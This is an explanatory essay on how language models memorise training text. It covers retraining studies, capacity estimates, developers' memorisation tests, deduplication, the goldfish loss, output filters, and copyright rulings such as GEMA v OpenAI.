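In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token sequences that the models completed exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

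When the researchers also deleted text that only partly overlapped with the sequences, the figure dropped to about 1%. Most of the 40% therefore came from near-duplicates and fragments that the exact search had missed. Some of the remaining completions followed patterns that a model can work out, such as counting. The researchers also trained a model to write a chosen text using training sets that contained no long piece of it.

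Some researchers conclude that checking for shared strings is a poor way to decide whether a text "was in" the training data. Morris and colleagues go further and argue that output alone doesn't prove memorisation. They trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, the share of training passages that the models completed fell almost to the share for unseen text. They attribute all the successful completions at that point to generalisation.

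Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that neither paper allows for near-duplicates among the passages it treats as unseen, and that a negative result for one procedure is not evidence about others. The reply fits Liu and colleagues' results well, since the stricter filter removed nearly all the completions. It works less well against Morris and colleagues, who were careful about duplicates. But their finding concerns average passages in a corpus without repetition, whereas a famous novel is atypical and repeated across the open web. The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both reject a match alone as proof and want a comparison with what a model could have predicted anyway.

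For a developer, the 40% is probably the most useful number in this dispute, because it means the next model may still be able to write a passage even after the developer deletes the exact copies from the training data.

### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues propose a different measure, based on the link between prediction and compression. A model has stored something about a passage if the passage compresses to fewer bits with that model than with a reference model that knows the language in general:

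stored bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with the trained model

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 30, the trained model has stored 70 bits about the passage. If the trained model needs at least as many bits as the reference model, the stored amount is zero.

To find the upper limit on how much a model can memorize, researchers trained models on random data, which has no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. Such data can be compressed further only by storing some of it. The researchers measured how many bits each trained model saved over the whole dataset, then repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The total rose with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At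 that rate, a model with a million weights could store about 5,100 of these sequences.

Storing each weight with twice the precision raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The measured capacity is a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. It also comes from models with at most 20 million weights that were trained for a million steps, whereas a large model is trained on most of its text only once. An earlier estimate by other researchers was around 2 bits per weight.

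On this rough estimate, a model with 8 billion weights would have room for about 29 billion bits. Such a model may train on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token, too few to hold a copy of its training data. But it could still memorise large parts of particular books, because its storage need not be spread evenly. If a novel has half a million characters and compresses to one bit per character, 29 billion bits would be enough for more than 50,000 novels, provided the model stored nothing else.

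### Who still reports a memorisation rate

Developers' reports have treated the rate as a measure of risk, and a low or falling rate as an achievement. According to Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, Meta's report on Llama 3 and Google's on Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, use the standard test. Google has published a series of such results, so its reports are the easiest to follow over time.

*Gemma* (2024), on Google's first family of small open models, reports a memorisation rate comparable to that of PaLM, an older Google model. About 50% more text counted as memorised when the test allowed small differences. The report calls the test a reasonable upper bound, but Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that it undercounts. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a rate below 0.1% and stresses that this is significantly lower than for earlier models of similar size. Code, wiki pages and scientific text had the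 highest rates.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a larger version of the test, with more than 700,000 documents. A continuation counts as exactly memorised if all 50 tokens match, and as approximately memorised if the edit distance is at most 10%. The section on memorisation and privacy says that such audits "quantify the risk" of near-copies. The memorisation rate was much lower than for any earlier Google model in the comparison, and a detector for personal information found none in the memorised output. The detector tends to raise false alarms, so this result is somewhat reassuring.

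Near-copies make up a growing share of what these tests find. The report gives the ratio of approximate to exact memorisation as 1.5 for Gemma and 14 for Gemini 1.5. The exact-match rate alone would therefore exaggerate the improvement, although approximate memorisation has also been falling.

An average over the corpus can also be low while some texts are thoroughly memorised. *dp sgd memorization*, a blog post on Google's small VaultGemma model, points out that a uniform sample of web text consists mostly of passages that occur only once, which models almost never memorise. VaultGemma's developers tested about a million passages sampled this way, but the blogger still got the model to produce the name and employer of a real person. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report recovering long passages of books from commercial models in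 2025. A rate below 0.1% for random training text, though accurate, is therefore a poor guide to how much of a bestseller a model will reproduce.

Google seems to have interrupted its series of published memorisation rates in 2026. The main text of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gives no memorisation rate and mentions the subject only when describing the training data, which the team filtered partly to reduce "the risk of recitation". Google may have run the test without publishing the result, and one family of open models is weak evidence of a wider change among large developers.

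Some smaller developers still publish results. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) describe a corpus of European Portuguese and test AMALIA, a model with 9 billion weights that was trained on an early version of it. They gave the model the first half of each of 1,000 documents and counted how many of the next words it reproduced before its first mistake. They also ran three other models on the same prompts, including EuroLLM, from which AMALIA was developed.

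| Correct words before the first mistake | AMALIA | EuroLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 99th percentile | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Longest run | 26 | 26 | 18 | 18 |

Vinagre and colleagues call the memorisation minimal. The comparison with EuroLLM supports this better than the low numbers do, because it gives a rough baseline for how predictable the text is, and AMALIA's extra training on the corpus barely changed the result. However, EuroLLM may have seen some of the same web pages, in which case the comparison would understate the memorisation. The measure also stops at the first wrong word, so it would miss a long copied stretch that began a little later.

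In *TildeOpen LLM*, a paper from the Latvian company Tilde, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 30 billion weights on 965 documents from the last part of its training data. They prompted the model with half of each document and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the rest. The overlap was substantial for 51 documents. Of these, 23 were collections of translated sentences and 13 were code, both of which are partly predictable. Another was an Estonian medical text that had appeared several times in the training data.

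Bergmanis and colleagues conclude that the risk of word-for-word reproduction is low. They had no unseen documents for comparison, so they could not separate predictable overlap from memorised text. They say the result supports their compliance with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to take technical measures against output that unlawfully copies protected training text.

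## Whether training rewards word-for-word recall, and how to reduce it

Tilde tested its model to show that it copied little training text, but the model's training objective rewards copying. The next-token loss on a training passage is lowest when the model gives every token in it a probability of 1. At each position, gradient descent pushes up the raw score that the network gives the actual next token before converting scores into probabilities. The push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor falls from 0.7 at p = 0.3 to 0.05 at p = 0.95, but the push is still towards exact recall.

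A passage that occurs once gets one such push per token, in a step shared with millions of other tokens, and a passage that occurs a thousand times gets a thousand pushes per token. For much-copied text, recall is also good prediction. After the opening words of the US Constitution, almost every page continues in the same way, so a model with the true probabilities would recite the text. People on the web continue "I really like" in countless ways, so the loss there is lowest when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

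### What the other objectives reward

Memorizing a passage lowers held-out loss only if the held-out text repeats it. Storing a blog post that appears once in the training data does not lower the loss on other text. Storing the Constitution helps if held-out documents quote it, unless developers first remove the overlap, as Magnusson and colleagues did for Paloma. When training passes over a corpus only once, storing a unique passage doesn't lower the recorded training loss either, because the program computes the loss before the model has learned from the passage. The update that follows still encourages storage, but this improves the recorded loss only if another copy appears later.

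Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss, often over several passes (16 for InstructGPT), so it rewards recall of the demonstrations, which contain far less text than the pretraining corpus. Preference rewards and checkable rewards apply to whole answers. A labeler comparing two bedtime stories gives no credit for matching a training document. Nor does a program that checks a number, except in the rare task that asks for a quotation. Developers also train chatbots to refuse requests for long quotations from protected works, which penalizes recitation. But the drift penalty favours staying close to the earlier model, so training with rewards probably leaves most stored passages in place.

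Benchmarks reward memory for facts, which doesn't require word-for-word recall. A model may have learned that Paris is the capital of France from thousands of differently worded sentences, and it can give the answer in any wording. To recite a passage, it must produce one particular string of tokens in order. Some uses need exact wording, and *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) mentions sacred texts, standard legal clauses and instructions for drug doses. Ordinary benchmarks hardly test for exact wording, and they reward recitation mainly by accident, when their questions have leaked into the training data.

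### Strengthening recall on purpose

Zhang and Emami created such leaks deliberately and then varied how strongly training rewarded recall. Their loss is a mixture:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides the network's raw scores by 0.1 before converting them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the sharpened values are 0.98 and 0.02.

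| | Ordinary loss | Sharpened loss |
|---|---|---|
| The 0.6 token is right | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| The 0.4 token is right | 0.92 | 4.07 |

The sharpened loss is close to zero wherever the correct token is clearly the most probable, and large wherever another token is more probable. A model that always outputs its most probable token fails to recite a passage if it has even one position of the second kind, since a single wrong token breaks the copy.

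The researchers trained six models on text that included 50 questions, with answers, from each of five benchmarks, and repeated these questions during training. They held out another 950 questions per benchmark. As α increased from 0 to 1, accuracy on the seen questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-2 Small, the fitted gain on the seen questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, was about 20 percentage points, while accuracy on the unseen ones changed by 0.2 points. With only 50 seen questions per benchmark, each answer is worth two points, so the smallest gains, of about three points, could be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for gains in all 30 combinations.

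Zhang and Emami suggest that the method is selective because it updates already confident predictions most strongly, but their own gradient formula implies the opposite. In the example above, the sharpened loss pushes the right token with a strength of 0.17 if it is ahead and 9.8 if it is behind. A simpler explanation is that only the leaked questions were repeated, and practising their exact wording did not help with other questions.

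The stronger reward also made the output less varied. The average word overlap between ten continuations of the same prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The loss also fell on passages from the ordinary corpus, and it stayed lower for passages made of common tokens than for passages made of rare ones. The researchers take this as evidence that models memorise frequent text more easily, but common tokens are easier to predict even without memorisation.

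A developer who rewarded recall in this way would get a better score on leaked questions but see no benefit on new ones. But the experiment only adds to the recall that ordinary training already produces, so it does not show what a model would lose if training produced less recall.

### Removing duplicates

Because repetition increases recall, the obvious first step is to remove copies from the training data. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. Deduplication also saves the computing power used to train on repeated text, so developers have reason to do it even if they don't care about memorisation. But they also have reasons to repeat some text, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best web pages.

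An exact search misses excerpts, lightly edited copies and copies with different formatting, which is why Liu and colleagues' retrained models could still complete many of the deleted sequences. A looser search catches more of these, but deleting everything it finds also removes more useful text. To remove every excerpt of a famous novel, a developer would have to cut the quotations from reviews, essays and forum posts, or discard those pages.

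### The goldfish loss

The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the text as it is and drops a fixed subset of tokens from the sum:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the n tokens that remain

The dropped tokens remain as context for later ones, but training never rewards the model for predicting them at those positions. If the model later starts to recite the passage, it has to predict them from general patterns it has learned in the language.

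Suppose training drops one token in four, and the model recalls the others perfectly and guesses the dropped ones correctly 80% of the time. A 50-token passage contains about 12 dropped tokens, so the model has a 0.8¹², or about 7%, chance of reproducing the whole passage. For a 200-token passage, with 50 dropped, the chance is about one in 70,000.

The method works only if training drops the same tokens every time the passage appears. If the choice were random each time, five readings would train the model on 99.9% of the tokens. The program therefore uses a hash, a fixed calculation that turns the preceding tokens into a number between 0 and 1, and drops the next token if the number is below one quarter. Identical preceding tokens always give the same number.

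### Apertus

The largest published test of the method is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. They dropped only one token in 50, chosen by a hash of the 50 tokens before it. Training therefore skipped about 300 billion predictions for each model, compared with 3.75 trillion if they had dropped one token in four.

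By the arithmetic above, such a light version should barely protect a short passage. A 50-token passage contains one dropped token on average, so the model would still reproduce the passage word for word 80% of the time. With ten tokens dropped from a 500-token passage, it would do so 11% of the time.

To test recall, the researchers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted the models with the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens of output with the book. One measure, Rouge-L, is the largest share of the book's tokens that also appear in the output in the same order, with gaps allowed. Another is the length of the longest unbroken match. The table gives averages for the larger model with 500-token prompts.

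| Times in the training data | 0 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L, most probable token each time | 17.8% | 18.4% | 18.3% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Rouge-L, tokens drawn at random | 17.5% | 17.8% | 17.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Longest match (tokens), most probable token each time | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The model's output overlapped hardly more with passages it had seen 128 times than with passages it had never seen. The first row alone would be weak evidence, because the model tended to fall into repetitive loops when it always chose the most probable token, and such loops match a book poorly even if the model has memorized it. Random sampling produced text nearly as varied as the books, and the overlap was still at the baseline.

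This result is better than the arithmetic predicts. If the model had stored every trained token and missed only the dropped ones, its output would match the book for dozens of tokens at a time. An average longest match of six or seven tokens suggests that it stored very little of most passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues propose that the gaps stop the model from associating a long passage with its opening tokens. Alternatively, 128 copies among 15 trillion tokens may lead to little memorization under any loss. The team did not train a second Apertus with the ordinary loss, so the main result is consistent with either explanation.

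In smaller runs that did include a comparison, the researchers trained pairs of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, one of each pair with the ordinary loss and the other with the goldfish loss. The goldfish loss kept recall low at all three sizes, though recall still rose slightly in the largest model for the most repeated passages. This is good evidence that the goldfish loss itself reduces recall, at least at that scale.

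The same pairs provide the only evidence on whether the goldfish loss lowers task performance. With 8 billion weights, the goldfish model was slightly better on HellaSwag (66.6 against 65.7) and on the harder half of ARC (46.7 against 46.0). With 1 billion weights, it was level on HellaSwag and about three points worse on the harder half of ARC (32.3 against 35.2). There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% of the targets would improve a model, so the differences are probably mostly chance variation between runs. Any drop in performance is too small for these tests to detect. They would also miss a loss of more advanced abilities, since all six models scored close to guessing on MMLU.

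Of the 10,672 test passages, 22 had a Rouge-L of at least 70%. All came from widely reprinted works, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution, which appear many times in the rest of the training data. The protection failed because changing any of the 50 preceding tokens changes the hash, and web copies of a poem often break lines in different places from the Gutenberg version. Each version then drops different tokens, so the model learns from one copy what another leaves out. With two such versions, only about one token in 2,500 is dropped in both.

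Like deduplication, the goldfish loss works worst on texts that people have copied widely in slightly different forms, which probably include today's bestsellers. It does help with a passage that repeats exactly, which a developer might include several times on purpose.

Recall may also depend on when the model saw a passage during training. Among the most strongly recalled passages, those from the first 9 trillion tokens of training were easier to elicit than those from the next 3 trillion. This is only weak evidence against the Olmo 3 team's assumption that text seen late in training is memorized most strongly, because the two sets of passages may also have differed in difficulty.

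### Filters and refusals

An output filter, applied after training, compares the model's answer with an index of protected text and blocks the answer when a matching run gets too long. Exact matching takes little compute but is easy to evade. For example, a filter that allows up to 50 matching tokens would never block a copy with one altered token in every 40. Allowing for small differences catches such copies but also blocks more legitimate quotation. The developer also needs to know which texts to put in the index.

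Hernández-Cano and colleagues object that a filter leaves the passage in the weights. They are also sceptical of unlearning, which tries to remove chosen passages from a trained model, because it requires a list of those passages and can damage the model's other abilities. A filter also offers little protection for an open model such as Apertus, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

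Refusal training has a similar limit. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, notes that models tuned as chatbots seldom output training text under the standard tests. The tuning makes recitation rarer in ordinary use, but these test results are poor evidence that the model no longer stores the text, since later fine-tuning can bring recall back.

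### Copyright law

The limits of filters and refusals matter legally if a court regards the model itself as a copy. The Munich Regional Court did so on 11 November 2025, in a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, brought against OpenAI over nine German songs. According to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*, the court held that memorising the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in answers both infringed copyright.

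The court's reasoning resembles the researchers' probability test. It refers to very high token probabilities for the memorised lyrics, often near 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. High probabilities are weaker evidence of memorisation when a chorus repeats, because the model can copy it from earlier in its own answer. OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court replied that a copy left in the finished model no longer serves that purpose.

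OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the decision concerned only a limited set of lyrics. It appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to the German music site laut.de (*KI-Urteil*, 2026), and no news of a decision had appeared by early December 2026. If the ruling stands, blocking the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers would address only one of the two infringements, so Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists licences and retraining alongside filters as possible ways to comply.

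Courts disagree about whether a model can be a copy of a work. In July 2026, the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. That ruling is not final either. In England, the High Court ruled in 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

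The EU's highest court has its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google, but it may leave the questions about training open. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026), in his advisory *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* of 3 November 2026, considers those questions inadmissible because nothing indicates that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He still analyses them and finds that training involves acts of reproduction. He also distinguishes facts from wording. A chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, but closely following its phrasing can infringe the publisher's rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

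American rulings have mostly concerned the copies developers make for training. In 2025, federal judges in California ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books was fair use, a copyright exception that allows some unlicensed copying. The judge in Meta's case stressed that the writers had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. A court in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from Ross, a company that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to develop a competing research service. In New York, claims by the New York Times and others that chatbot answers copied their work have survived early attempts to dismiss them.

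According to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), no American court had decided as of August 2026 whether a model is itself a copy of a work it has memorised. If it is, every download of an open model's weights makes another copy, even if nobody prompts the model for the text. Lemley and Cooper expect that, under current law, courts will find a copy only when the work is easy to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Anthropic, Meta and Stability AI in some of these disputes, but he had no clients as of July 2026.

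Their test would give different results for different books in the same model. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but few people would call the novel straightforward to extract, because extracting most of the memorised text would take an unrealistic number of attempts. By contrast, researchers have extracted the entire first Harry Potter book from that model, nearly word for word, in one continuous run. A court that applied the test could well find that the model contains a copy of the Harry Potter book but not of *The Da Vinci Code*.

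Under the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign agree to respect opt-outs that websites publish in machine-readable form and to take the measures against copied output that Tilde cited. The Apertus team applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older web crawls as well, which reduced its main English source from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. The chapter sets no limit on what a model's weights may store, so a developer could meet its requirement on outputs with a good filter and still infringe copyright under the Munich court's reading.
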